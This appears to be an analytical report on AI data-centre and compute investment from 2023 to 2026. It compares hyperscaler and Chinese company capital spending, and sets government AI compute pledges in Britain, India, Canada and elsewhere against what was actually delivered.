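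Those power plants were supposed to save time. The developer at Abilene, Crusoe, finished the first two buildings in about a year, but the next two were late. Amazon began building a grid-powered site in Indiana for Anthropic at about the same time as construction began at Abilene. The Indiana site passed 1 gigawatt in March 2026, about five times Abilene's capacity at the time, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Until Texas approved a larger gas plant at Shackelford in November 2026, the developers there had permission to generate less than half the power the campus needed, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*.

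Stargate's spending is split among several companies rather than drawn from a single $500 billion fund. Developers such as Crusoe and Vantage build the sites, and Oracle or SoftBank buys the hardware that OpenAI uses. Oracle was due to own the hardware for more than four-fifths of the capacity planned in April, so much of the pledge depends on Oracle's ability to borrow. Oracle told investors in October that it did not expect positive free cash flow until the second half of its 2027–28 fiscal year, according to a Reuters report on cash.ch. The cost of the equipment already running is the most reliable minimum estimate of what Stargate's partners have financed.

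### Headlines and contracts

Alphabet has promised its suppliers far more than the amount announced for Stargate. At the end of September 2026, it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. The purchase commitments equal more than four and a half years of capex at its 2026 rate, although they also include energy and inventory. Microsoft had $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres, according to its annual report (quoted in techstock01's *Microsoft*).

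These sums are stronger evidence of future investment than Stargate's $500 billion, which was an intention, because suppliers can enforce the contracts behind them. They still can't be used to predict one year's capex. Microsoft's leases start at various times up to its 2033 fiscal year, and since the accounting change, many of them may never appear in capex.

Contracts can also fail or change. In October 2026, Microsoft reduced an agreement with the cloud company Nscale because of delays to its power supply. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the Abilene site from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts, but Microsoft took over the adjacent capacity. A count of OpenAI's plans alone would include a cancellation at Abilene, even though construction continued.

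### How investors reacted in October 2026

The four companies spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow. Over the previous twelve months, the four had combined free cash flow of $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

Epoch AI had projected in June that the cash capex of the four companies and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow that quarter. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* finds that the five spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarters, $31.8 billion more than their operating cash flow. Only Microsoft's operating cash flow covered its spending.

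The others had to draw on savings or raise money. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had issued well over $200 billion of bonds since January. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of new shares and Meta $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on 29 October, the day after it published its results, reducing its market value by about $500 billion. Amazon lost about 7% and Meta 6%, while Microsoft gained about 4% in after-hours trading. Six months earlier, Alphabet's shares had risen almost 7% after hours when it raised its spending forecast, because its cloud business was growing quickly. The shares fell in October even though cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year.

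Capex wasn't the only reason. Alphabet had spent $51.4 billion, less than the $55.1 billion analysts expected, and left its guidance for the year unchanged. But its search revenue grew 12%, when analysts had expected 15% (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Its free cash flow was about negative $9 billion, when analysts had expected it to roughly break even. A European fine and inventory for chip sales contributed to the shortfall. Investors seem to have worried that the business paying for the data centres was weakening as their cost rose.

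In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52% expected a hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, up from 30% in October, according to Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה*. Only 16% wanted companies to raise their capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020. Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* reported that an index of chip companies' shares had fallen 27% since early October.

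Amazon expected its capex to be "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Nvidia's November results showed no drop in orders. *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, on the investor site aktiencheck.de, reports that Nvidia sold about $60 billion of data-centre products to hyperscalers in one quarter and forecast total revenue of $130 billion for the next. But Nvidia's suppliers start making its chips months before delivery, so if a hyperscaler decided in November to cut its orders, the cut might not affect Nvidia's sales until the spring of 2027.

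## How much of what governments pledged after ChatGPT was delivered?

The hyperscalers spent more in 2025 than they had first forecast, while governments outside China mostly spent less than they had announced or spent the money years later. The table covers the programmes that can be tracked through budget papers, audits and official answers. "Budgeted" means that a government had assigned the money to particular years or a particular project.

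| Programme | Pledged | Headline sum | New public money | Budgeted | Paid out | Running by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, AI Research Resource, first stage | March 2023 | £250 million | All | £250 million | Probably most, since the machines are complete | About 6,500 AI accelerators |
| Britain, Edinburgh supercomputer | March 2023, again June 2025 | £800 million, then up to £750 million | All | £750 million | – | None |
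| Britain, AI Research Resource, expansion | July 2025 | Over £1 billion | All | – | – | None by April 2026 |
| India, IndiaAI Mission | March 2024 | ₹103.7 billion | All | ₹19.7 billion over three years | ₹2.8 billion by December 2025 | About 7,400 chips in use, rented from private firms |
| Canada, AI compute strategy | April 2024 | C$2 billion | All, though C$700 million supports private data centres | C$2 billion over five years | – | No national AI supercomputer |

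### Britain's first two machines

The British government made its first large computing pledge in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing* (Coveney and Highfield, 2024) puts the pledge at £900 million for two projects. One was an exascale supercomputer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. The other was the AI Research Resource, a group of AI supercomputers for universities, companies and public bodies.

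A month later the government promised £100 million to a new taskforce on advanced AI models. The taskforce needed staff more than buildings, so it could start quickly. Within seven months ministers had turned it into the AI Safety Institute.

The computers took longer to deliver. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the resource's £250 million first stage paid for Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, and Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol. According to a parliamentary answer by the minister Kanishka Narayan, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Isambard-AI was still under construction in July 2024, and early users of Dawn had about 400 Intel chips. The full service opened a year later, 28 months after the pledge, with 5,448 Nvidia chips at Bristol and 1,024 Intel chips at Cambridge.

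By April 2026 neither machine had grown. In its Compute Roadmap of July 2025, the government had promised more than £1 billion to make the AI Research Resource twenty times larger by 2030. With capacity unchanged, it would have to nearly double every year from April 2026 to reach that target by the end of 2030.

Even if the government delivers its plan in full, Britain's share of the world's AI computing power will probably shrink. Epoch AI estimates that world capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, which implies a twentyfold increase in about two and a half years. The British plan allows more than twice as long for the same increase.

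### The Edinburgh supercomputer

In October 2023 the government chose the University of Edinburgh to host the exascale machine, due to start running in 2025. The university spent £31 million on a new wing for it. On 2 August 2024, four weeks after Labour won a general election, the new government said it would not fund the machine, according to DatacenterDynamics' *University of Edinburgh's vice chancellor lobbies politicians to restore exascale supercomputer funding*. It withdrew £1.3 billion in all, £800 million from Edinburgh and £500 million from a planned expansion of the AI Research Resource. ITPro's *£1.3 billion in funding for AI and tech projects scrapped by government* also reported the cuts.

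The two parties still disagree about what the government cancelled. Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, said the "money never existed" and that the Conservatives had made promises without funding them, according to The Stack's *Labour does a Scottish supercomputer U-turn*. If Kyle was right, his government withdrew a pledge but no allocated money. The university's £31 million shows that the host, at least, took the pledge seriously.

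*DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, attributes the cancellation to "short-term affordability challenges". It also shows that the Conservatives had delayed the project for years before Labour cancelled it. Officials commissioned a business case for an exascale machine before 2021 but did not approve it. Reviews in 2021 and 2023 again found that the machine was needed, and the second recommended starting at once to finish by 2026.

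Labour reversed its decision after ten months. In June 2025 it confirmed up to £750 million for a national supercomputer at Edinburgh, according to *University set to host £750m National Supercomputer* (2025) by EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre. Including the expansion of the AI Research Resource, the government had promised at least £1.75 billion, more than it had withdrawn.

The university's new computer will not quite match the one it lost. The National Audit Office expects it to reach exascale speed only in the best case. The £750 million also has to cover five years of running costs and a reserve for overruns, so it is not comparable with a company's capital spending. Builders finished the frame of the building that will house the computer in September 2026, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026). But that autumn the buyers had still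 not chosen the computer itself, which was due to enter service in the first quarter of 2028 (EPCC, 2026).

Delay is unusually damaging for this kind of project because a supercomputer is useful for only about five years. Edinburgh's current machine, ARCHER2, opened 18 months late in 2021 as the 22nd fastest in the world. The National Audit Office calculates that it would have ranked 13th if it had opened on time. By early 2026 it had fallen to 88th, and it is due to close at least 13 months before its successor starts. Buying later does get newer chips, which do more calculations per pound, but researchers have to manage without them in the meantime.

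Repeated announcements of the same machine can also look like new money. In June 2026, Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026), a Malay-language news report, described £750 million for a national AI supercomputer as a new allocation. The government had promised Edinburgh the same amount a year earlier. These could be two machines with the same price, but anyone adding up the announcements risks counting one machine twice.

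### India's chips and India's cash

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024, with a budget of ₹103.7 billion (about $1.25 billion at the time) over five years. The mission was to subsidise computing power, Indian language models, start-ups, training and public datasets. *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), a report by Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, gives the clearest record of any of these programmes because it lists budgets and payments side by side. India's fiscal year runs from April to March.

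| Fiscal year | Ministry's request (₹ billion) | First budget (₹ billion) | Revised budget (₹ billion) | Paid out (₹ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| 2025–26 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 8.0 | 2.6 (to 31 December) |
| 2026–27 | 20.0 | 10.0 | – | – |

The ministry paid out only 3.5% of the mission's first-year budget. By the end of 2025, more than a third of the way through the five-year mission, it had paid out 2.7% of the total. If it spends all of its revised 2025–26 budget and its 2026–27 budget, it will have spent ₹18 billion after three years. It would then need to spend about ₹43 billion in each of the last two years, more than four times its latest annual budget.

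Officials told the committee that they had spent the early period setting up institutions, consulting and writing guidelines, and that work had since sped up. The finance ministry cut the budget because the ministry had spent so little in the first half of 2025–26. ThePrint reported that the committee instead criticised the ministry for failing to persuade the finance ministry to provide enough money at the start of each year. For IndiaAI, the ministry's own slowness is the better explanation, because it received all the money it had requested for the first two years and couldn't use it.

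Other accounts make delivery look better because they count the money at an earlier stage. *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* (Menon, 2026) treats the ministry's revised budget for 2025–26 as spending, which puts spending at 40% of that year's original budget. Takshashila's *India AI Mission* (2026) describes more than ₹11 billion of computing subsidies as already "disbursed". That is four times the mission's total payments by December, so the figure probably refers to subsidies that officials had awarded. The personal website veda.ng, citing a parliamentary answer, reports that the mission's agency had received ₹4.0 billion by 9 February 2026, but this was a transfer from a ministry, and the agency might not yet have paid anyone.

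The government has a much more impressive figure for chips. It aimed for 10,000 graphics processors and had more than 38,000 by December 2025, according to Menon. This took little government cash because private cloud companies own the chips. They offer them at agreed prices, and the state pays part of the bill when an approved user rents one.

According to veda.ng, the Economic Times reported from an official letter that cloud companies had committed 33,099 chips, of which IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 to users. Those users were running 7,418, or 22% of the chips committed.

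Low use of the chips could account for much of the mission's low spending. The start-up Sarvam AI was to receive ₹987 million towards the ₹2.47 billion cost of renting 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months, according to veda.ng, which draws on press accounts. That is about ₹480,000 per chip per year. At that rate, subsidising all 38,000 chips would cost ₹18 billion a year, and subsidising 7,418 would cost ₹3.6 billion. The mission paid out ₹2.6 billion in nine months of 2025–26, an annual rate of ₹3.4 billion. This is close to the ₹3.6 billion estimate partly by luck, since many of the chips are cheaper than H100s and the mission also pays for other things.

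India's approach therefore made capacity available quickly, and the cloud companies rather than the state bore the risk of paying for idle machines. The companies may ask for firmer guarantees before adding the 20,000 extra chips the government announced in February 2026.

### Canada's two years of preparation

Canada set aside C$2 billion over five years for AI computing in its April 2024 budget. In a consultation that summer, it heard from more than 1,000 people and organisations, according to the Government of Canada's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*. It published a spending plan in December. Hemmadi (2024), in *Canada to spend hundreds of millions to build new AI supercomputer*, reported that C$700 million would help finance data centres and C$300 million would subsidise companies' purchases of computing power.

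The other C$1 billion was for public computing. Up to C$705 million of it was for a new national supercomputer, according to *Canada's AI Efforts in 2025*, a review by the law firm Bennett Jones. Another C$200 million was to strengthen existing facilities sooner, according to *Canadian sovereign AI*.

The supercomputer has been the slowest part. In February 2025 the government gave interested organisations six weeks to describe their ideas. It opened formal applications only on 15 April 2026, with a deadline of 1 June, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026). Full bids were therefore due more than two years after the budget. BriefGlance's *Canada's AI Sovereignty Play* reports that a newer national strategy aims for a leading supercomputer by 2031, and that the computing subsidy will get another C$700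 million. The government was therefore adding to the total it had pledged while builders were still waiting for a contract.

The programme's funding was secure. Canada's next budget kept the programme going under a new prime minister from the same party. Most of the delay came from designing the scheme and choosing applicants, which a legislature can't speed up by approving more money.

### What the headline sums contained

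The largest announcements of the period promised little direct public spending on AI.

| Announcement | Headline sum | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, November 2024 | ¥10 trillion by fiscal 2030 | About ¥6 trillion in grants and similar support, the rest in investment and loan guarantees, for chips as well as AI |
| France, February 2025 | €109 billion | Mostly private and foreign investment, including €30–50 billion from the United Arab Emirates |
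| European Union, InvestAI, February 2025 | €200 billion | €150 billion in private promises, €50 billion in public money |
| South Korea, National Growth Fund, 2025 | ₩150 trillion over five years | Public and private money for many industries, with ₩50 trillion for AI and chips |
| Britain, Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone, August 2026 | £300 million | Loans, mostly from private lenders, with a state guarantee of £202 million |

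At most a quarter of InvestAI was public money, and some of that wasn't new. The European Commission said its first contributions would come from existing EU programmes. It reserved €20 billion of the total for "gigafactories", very large sites for training AI models. France announced its €109 billion in the same week, so some investors may be counted in both totals.

The EU's AI factories are smaller and easier to verify. In December 2024 the EU's supercomputing body chose the first seven, which combine AI computers with help for researchers and start-ups. They are at or alongside established supercomputing centres, which already had staff, buildings and power. EU and national funding for the seven came to about €1.5 billion, less than 1% of InvestAI's headline figure.

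South Korea's figures depend heavily on what people count as AI investment. OpenAI's *AI in South Korea* (2025) describes the whole ₩150 trillion fund as a pledge of AI investment, though the fund assigns only ₩50 trillion to AI and chips together. The ₩10 trillion ($6.7 billion) planned for 2026 may not all be for AI either. APP quotes Lee Eog-weon, the chairman of the financial regulator, counting it as part of the ₩50 trillion for both industries. It is exactly one-fifth of that five-year total, so it looks more like an even division of the money than a sum of approved projects.

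If South Korea invests the full ₩10 trillion, the total will be about 23 times the annual average of its 2018 AI plan. The two aren't equivalent, because the state hopes to recover what the fund invests. By March 2026 the government had named the first seven projects, including one to develop a Korean rival to Nvidia. Neither the list nor the ₩10 trillion can count as spending, because the government chooses projects before it pays for them.

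The Lanarkshire package shows that a large investment announcement can involve little public cost. The Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* names three commercial banks, a state-owned Scottish bank and Siemens' finance arm as the lenders. Britain's National Wealth Fund guarantees £202 million of the loans, which costs it money only if the developer fails to repay. If the fund expected to lose 5% of the guaranteed amount, the cost would be about £10 million, a thirtieth of the £300 million announced. The package would still fund the data centres, but mostly with private money.

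Britain's government promised £180 million to buy technology from young AI companies. It awarded the first two contracts on 2 December 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme* puts their values at £3.1 million and £2 million, together 2.8% of the pledge.

### Proposals without appropriations in the United States

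The best-known American figures were recommendations to Congress. In January 2023 a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give academics computers, data and software. The task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year.

The National Science Foundation opened a pilot version in January 2024. It relied on the agencies' existing budgets and on donated services, including $30 million from Nvidia and $20 million from Microsoft. Those two donations equal about 12% of one year's budget under the full proposal. The pilot started only a year after the task force reported, partly because it used existing computers.

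In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators published a roadmap in which they called for the federal government to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research, a target they took from an earlier national commission. The roadmap provided no money, so the $32 billion was a recommendation rather than a government pledge.

OpenAI's Korean report gives a much larger figure for American spending, $328 billion between 2019 and 2023, or about $66 billion a year. That figure must cover much more than federal research, because otherwise the senators, who were plainly asking for an increase, would have been proposing to halve federal spending on AI. It therefore can't serve as evidence of a public response to ChatGPT.

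### How long delivery took

The next table shows each delay, measured from the first pledge. Some dates are the latest possible ones, because official sources show only that the event had happened by then.

| Case | First pledge | First payment | First running machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, AI Research Resource | March 2023 | Probably by July 2024 (16 months) | Limited access by July 2024 (16 months), full service in July 2025 (28 months) |
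| Britain, Edinburgh | March 2023 | By August 2024 (17 months), by the university | Expected December 2027 (57 months) |
| IndiaAI Mission | March 2024 | By March 2025 (13 months) | By December 2025 (21 months) |
| Canada, national supercomputer | April 2024 | After 1 June 2026 (at least 25 months) | Planned by 2031 (about seven years) |

The projects with the shortest delays to a running machine relied on existing businesses or expertise. India rented chips from existing cloud companies, and Britain put its first two machines at universities that had experience running supercomputers. Canada began with neither a builder nor a site, but its planned machine is also a larger undertaking than Britain's Dawn, so administrative speed alone doesn't explain its long delay.

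Edinburgh's 57 months include a cancellation. Counting from the revival in June 2025 gives 30 months, close to the 28 that the AI Research Resource needed. Two cases from one country are weak evidence for a general rule, but they suggest that building a public supercomputer may take about two and a half years once a government has committed the money, and that political decisions may account for most of the remaining time.

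### What made delivery more likely

Having a site that already has electricity has the clearest effect on delivery. A new grid connection can take several years in Britain. The National Audit Office says the Edinburgh computer can start in 2027 only because the university had already paid for a 30-megawatt connection. Without that connection, money alone could not have avoided the wait in June 2025.

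A change of government mainly threatens projects that are little more than promises. Labour dropped the exascale machine and the planned expansion of the AI Research Resource but kept Dawn and Isambard-AI, which were already under construction. Cancelling those two would have wasted work the state had paid for. The incoming ministers were also looking for savings, and projects without signed main contracts are easy to cut.

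Long budgets help when the money can move between years. UK Research and Innovation, the agency that funds British research infrastructure, did not let its projects bring spending forward between November 2023 and July 2025, even though it knew other projects were running late. Its infrastructure fund underspent by £81 million, or 18%, according to the National Audit Office. By contrast, the Treasury has promised Britain's quantum computing centre at least £287 million over ten years. The centre also got permission to start some work early, and rented laboratory space nearby when its own building was late.

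India's experience shows that approving a multi-year budget does not guarantee the funding. Its cabinet approved five years of spending in one decision, but the finance ministry still set the amount each year and cut it when payments were slow, so slow spending in one year reduced the money available for the next.

An existing agency does not reliably predict quick delivery. IndiaAI had to write its rules before it could pay anyone, which explains some of its slow start. But UK Research and Innovation had existed since 2018, and the National Audit Office still found that it and its ministry had acted too slowly to replace ARCHER2. They had no overall strategy for computing until July 2025.

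Other British scientific projects also ran into trouble. Of the 24 projects under way in the infrastructure fund in December 2025, 14 were expected to achieve their aims without a major threat to delivery. The other ten included laboratories and a research aircraft, which the agency decided to retire after spending £46 million upgrading it. Public science projects often run late or shrink, but delay matters more for AI because the private companies buying the same chips were expanding much faster.

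## How did Chinese companies and the Chinese state respond?

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, more than tripled its capex in 2024, the year before DeepSeek released R1. Capex rose from 23.9 billion yuan ($3.4 billion) in 2023 to 76.8 billion yuan ($10.7 billion) in 2024, according to RTÉ (2025). None of the four American hyperscalers increased capex as fast in any year from 2023 to 2025.

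The table shows Tencent's spending by half-year. The 2024 split is calculated from Tencent (2025), and the 2026 figures come from The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* (2026).

| Period | Capex (billion yuan) | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | 8.4 | – |
| July–December 2023 | 15.5 | – |
| January–June 2024 | 23.1 | +176% |
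| July–December 2024 | 53.7 | +246% |
| January–June 2025 | 46.6 | +102% |
| July–December 2025 | 32.6 | −39% |
| January–June 2026 | 84.7 | +82% |
| July–September 2026 | 81.4 | +527% |

Tencent's capital expenditure was 18.0 billion yuan (about $2.6 billion) in 2022. If it had grown 25% a year, the faster of the two trends applied to the American companies, it would have reached 22.5 billion yuan in 2023 and 28.1 billion in 2024. Actual spending was 6% above that trend in 2023 and 173% above it in 2024. The response was clear by the first half of 2024, 13 to 19 months after ChatGPT's release. By this measure, Tencent responded later than Microsoft, at about the same time as AWS, and earlier than Alphabet and Meta. Measured against the slower trend of 10% a year, its spending had already clearly increased in 2023.

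### Why was 2023 so weak?

Chinese companies released dozens of large language models in 2023, but Tencent's capital expenditure that year was only a twelfth of Microsoft's. The number of models is a poor measure of spending, as it was for GPT-3's early rivals, because companies could train them cheaply on chips they already owned or rented.

Part of the weakness extended beyond China. The four American hyperscalers' combined capex fell 3% in 2023, while Tencent's rose 33%, though from a very low level.

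There are four common explanations for that low level. The first is American export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia responded with slower versions for Chinese customers, such as the H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3. A year later the United States tightened the rules to cover those too. The other explanations are a slow economy, stockpiling of Nvidia chips before new rules took effect, and the Chinese government's crackdown on technology companies, which began in late 2020.

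| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened at Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Spending stays low while the rules are strict | Capex tripled in the year after the rules became stricter |
| Crackdown on technology firms | Companies cut costs and return cash instead of expanding | Tencent cut costs and doubled its share buybacks |
| Slow economy | Companies have little cash or growth | Revenue grew 7% in late 2023, and free cash flow was $24 billion for the year |
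| Stockpiling | Purchases jump before a new rule, then fall | Capex fell only 6% after the October 2023 rules |

Corporate caution best explains why Tencent didn't buy more computing hardware. In March 2024 its president, Martin Lau, stressed efficiency and "disciplined resource allocation", according to the *Q4 2023 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). Tencent planned to return at least $16.9 billion to shareholders that year, five times its 2023 capex, so it could have afforded much more hardware. Lau also said that Tencent had just finished a long internal review of its financial services to satisfy regulators, so the regulatory crackdown was still taking up managers' time.

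It is harder to say how much of the caution came from the crackdown. Meta also cut costs in 2023, bought back shares and spent less on data centres, without any comparable pressure from its government. Weak consumer demand could have made Tencent's managers cautious even though the company had plenty of cash.

Export controls may still have delayed some purchases. Chips were scarce everywhere in 2023, and Chinese buyers had to wait for versions they could legally import. Tencent's order records would help to distinguish between the explanations. Large unfilled orders in 2023 would mean that the company had wanted to spend more and couldn't, while few orders would support the case for caution.

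### What R1 changed

In February 2025, about a month after R1's release, Alibaba announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. NDTV Profit's *Alibaba’s AI Arm Surges 34% Though Big Spending Slashes Profit* says the plan set Alibaba apart from most of its Chinese competitors. The timing doesn't prove that R1 caused the announcement, since a company is unlikely to prepare a plan of that size in a month.

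In March 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, warned that American companies were overinvesting. But by November its chief executive, Eddie Wu, was dismissing talk of a bubble and considering "aggressive" investment to keep up with demand.

Tencent told investors in March 2025 that its capital spending would rise to a "low teens" percentage of revenue. Morningstar (2025) put the plan at about 90 billion yuan, 17% more than in 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that the same results drew attention to Tencent's AI plans because DeepSeek had spurred on its Chinese rivals. Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, said the company had decided to use open models alongside its own, much as it publishes both its own games and other developers'.

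DeepSeek's success gave Tencent reasons both to buy more chips and to buy fewer. Tencent built DeepSeek's technology into several of its products, which needed more computing power for inference as more people used them. But in May 2025 Lau said that even a smaller cluster of chips could produce very good training results. He expected Tencent's existing high-end chips to last for "a few more generations" of models, according to KrASIA's *Tencent says chip stockpile can power AI training for “generations”*.

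Tencent's spending shows little sign of an immediate response to R1. Its capex reached 36.6 billion yuan in the last quarter of 2024, which ended three weeks before R1's release, then fell for three quarters, to 13.0 billion. Spending for all of 2025 was 79.2 billion yuan, only 3% more than in 2024. The first clear rise came 14 to 17 months after R1's release, in April to June 2026, when Tencent spent 52.8 billion yuan, nearly three times as much as a year earlier.

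Even that rise may have had little to do with R1. By then Tencent was running WorkBuddy, an AI agent for office work. By the autumn, WorkBuddy was handling more than 100 trillion tokens a day, as many as Google had claimed for all its services. If agents created most of the new demand, R1 may have affected Chinese budgets mainly through the spending plans made in early 2025.

### How much did a lack of chips hold back?

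Stockpiling explains the fall in 2025 much better than the weakness of 2023. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for sales of the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for China after the 2023 rules. KrASIA reports that ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba and Tencent had already bought billions of dollars' worth of H20s. Tencent's capex was high in the two quarters before the new requirement and low in the three after it, as we would expect if it had stockpiled chips.

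Tencent spent about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion), or 12%, less than its guidance. If it had kept spending at its first-quarter rate of about 27.5 billion yuan a quarter, it would have spent 31 billion yuan more over the year. The second figure is probably too high, because some of the first quarter's purchases were for the stockpile. Neither estimate includes orders that Tencent never planned because it knew it couldn't get the chips.

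Tencent's cloud customers felt the chip shortage most because the company used scarce chips itself before renting them out, which limited its cloud revenue. In May 2026 its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said that more Chinese-made chips would come into use in the second half of the year, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s First-Quarter Profit Jumps 21% as Capex Tops USD4.4 Billion*. Tencent's capital spending then reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025.

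This is good evidence that supply had been the main limit, because Mitchell predicted the new chips before the spending appeared. Outsiders hadn't expected anything so large. In May, 聯合新聞網's *字節跳動AI投資大加碼 今年資本支出將達9,300億元* (2026) gave market forecasts of 90–100 billion yuan for Tencent's capex in 2026, but the company had spent 166 billion by the end of September. Rising memory prices worldwide also contributed to Chinese companies' spending.

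In November 2026 the United States restricted remote access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres, which Chinese companies had been renting to get around the export controls. Mitchell said the rules wouldn't hurt Tencent's cloud revenue much, because customers were mainly running models, which domestic chips could handle. But training was more exposed, and Lau expected the rules to slow Tencent's next model, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*.

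The new rules may therefore affect what Tencent buys more than how much it spends. HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* (2026) reports that the company expects capex to stay near its current level through 2027 and to ease from 2028. If Tencent has to replace rented Nvidia chips with Chinese chips that it buys, its capex could even rise while it has less computing power for training.

### The 2026 figures

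Alibaba spent 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, almost exactly a third of its three-year plan. It then spent 50.5 billion between July and September, 60% more than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. If the plan runs from April 2025 and Alibaba keeps spending at that rate, it will use up the 380 billion around the middle of 2027, about nine months early. Wu has already said that spending will exceed the original target, cash.ch's *Chinesischer KI-Boom* reports. (The plan covers AI and cloud infrastructure, while the capex figures cover the whole company, so the real margin may be smaller.)

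ByteDance is probably the largest Chinese spender, but it is a private company and its figures come from unnamed sources.

| Reported in 2026 | ByteDance's plan for the year |
|---|---|
| January | 160 billion yuan, about half of it for chips |
| Early May | Over 200 billion yuan |
| Later report in May | 400–500 billion yuan under discussion |

The first figure comes from Tech Digest's *TikTok parent company targets $23 billion AI spend* (2026), which calls it a significant increase on 2025. But The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (2026) puts ByteDance's 2025 capex at about $25 billion, which would make the January plan a small cut. The largest plan, of up to $70 billion, also comes from The Straits Times (the $89 billion in its headline is in Singapore dollars). ByteDance reviews its budget at least every quarter, so actual spending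 could be very different.

ByteDance would have to get part of the money for the largest plan, $70 billion, from outside. It made $20 billion in profit in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. At that rate, it would make $40 billion for the year, $30 billion less than the plan requires. 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) reports that ByteDance recently borrowed about $30 billion from banks, the largest loan in its history. Profit isn't the same as cash available for investment, so the similarity between the loan and the shortfall may be a coincidence, but a loan of that size makes the larger plans more believable.

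Alibaba also needed outside money. It raised about $10 billion by selling shares in August 2026, and its free cash flow over the six months to September was negative 79.1 billion yuan ($11.8 billion), mainly because of spending on cloud infrastructure, according to Alibaba (2026). Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, spends much less. Analysts expected its capex to be about 40 billion yuan ($6 billion) in 2026.

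### State funds and bank loans

The Chinese state responded mostly through investment funds and banks rather than ordinary budgets. It set up the third phase of its national chip fund in May 2024 and a national AI fund in January 2025, then announced plans for a state-backed venture fund in March 2025. The state-owned Bank of China also announced a five-year financing programme for AI companies in January 2025. The AI fund was set up days before R1 was released, so it can't have been a reaction to that model.

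As with Tianjin's funds in 2018, the announced sizes are a poor guide to how much the funds have invested. For example, the state might register a fund at 100 billion yuan. Its shareholders might pay in 30 billion over the first three years, and its managers might invest 20 billion of that. If 15 billion went to chip factories that also supply phones and cars, companies working mainly on AI would have received 5 billion, a twentieth of the announced size.

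Adding the funds together would overstate the total further. The national chip fund invests in the national AI fund, so some capital is counted in both. Bank lending also overlaps with company spending, because a company that borrows to buy servers reports the purchase as its own capex.

Beijing has also influenced AI spending without paying for it. Feng (2026) reports in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that ByteDance has given Chinese-made chips a larger share of its budget, partly to reduce its exposure to American policy and partly because the government wants it to. 聯合新聞網 reports that about 70% of the chips in Alibaba's three-year plan are to be Chinese. These orders may help Chinese chipmakers more than a fund's investment would, because a chipmaker with guaranteed customers can borrow and expand. The orders don't appear in any public budget because the treasury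 doesn't pay for them.

### Why local data centres stood idle

Local governments delivered many of the computing centres they had promised, but MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that many of the AI data centres built in the rush after ChatGPT were unused. In Britain and Canada, by contrast, researchers were waiting for computers that governments had not yet built.

Local targets help to explain the building of new computing centres. Officials' careers depend partly on investment and growth in their areas, and a new centre provides both, whether or not anyone rents it. Chips also count towards targets for installed capacity as soon as they are in place, even if nobody uses them. State-owned companies and property developers with little experience of AI joined in because governments were offering land, cheap electricity and subsidies.

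A large total of installed chips can also be useless to an AI laboratory. Suppose ten cities each build a centre with 1,000 accelerators. The official total would be 10,000, but a laboratory that needs 8,000 chips wired together couldn't train its model at any of them. Many centres also mixed different kinds of chips, which makes it harder to run one program across them, or were in remote provinces with cheap power, too far from users for services that need a quick reply.

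R1 probably made the problem worse. Small companies that had planned to train their own models could now download a better one, so they no longer needed to rent training clusters. They still needed inference, but the idle centres were often badly suited to it.

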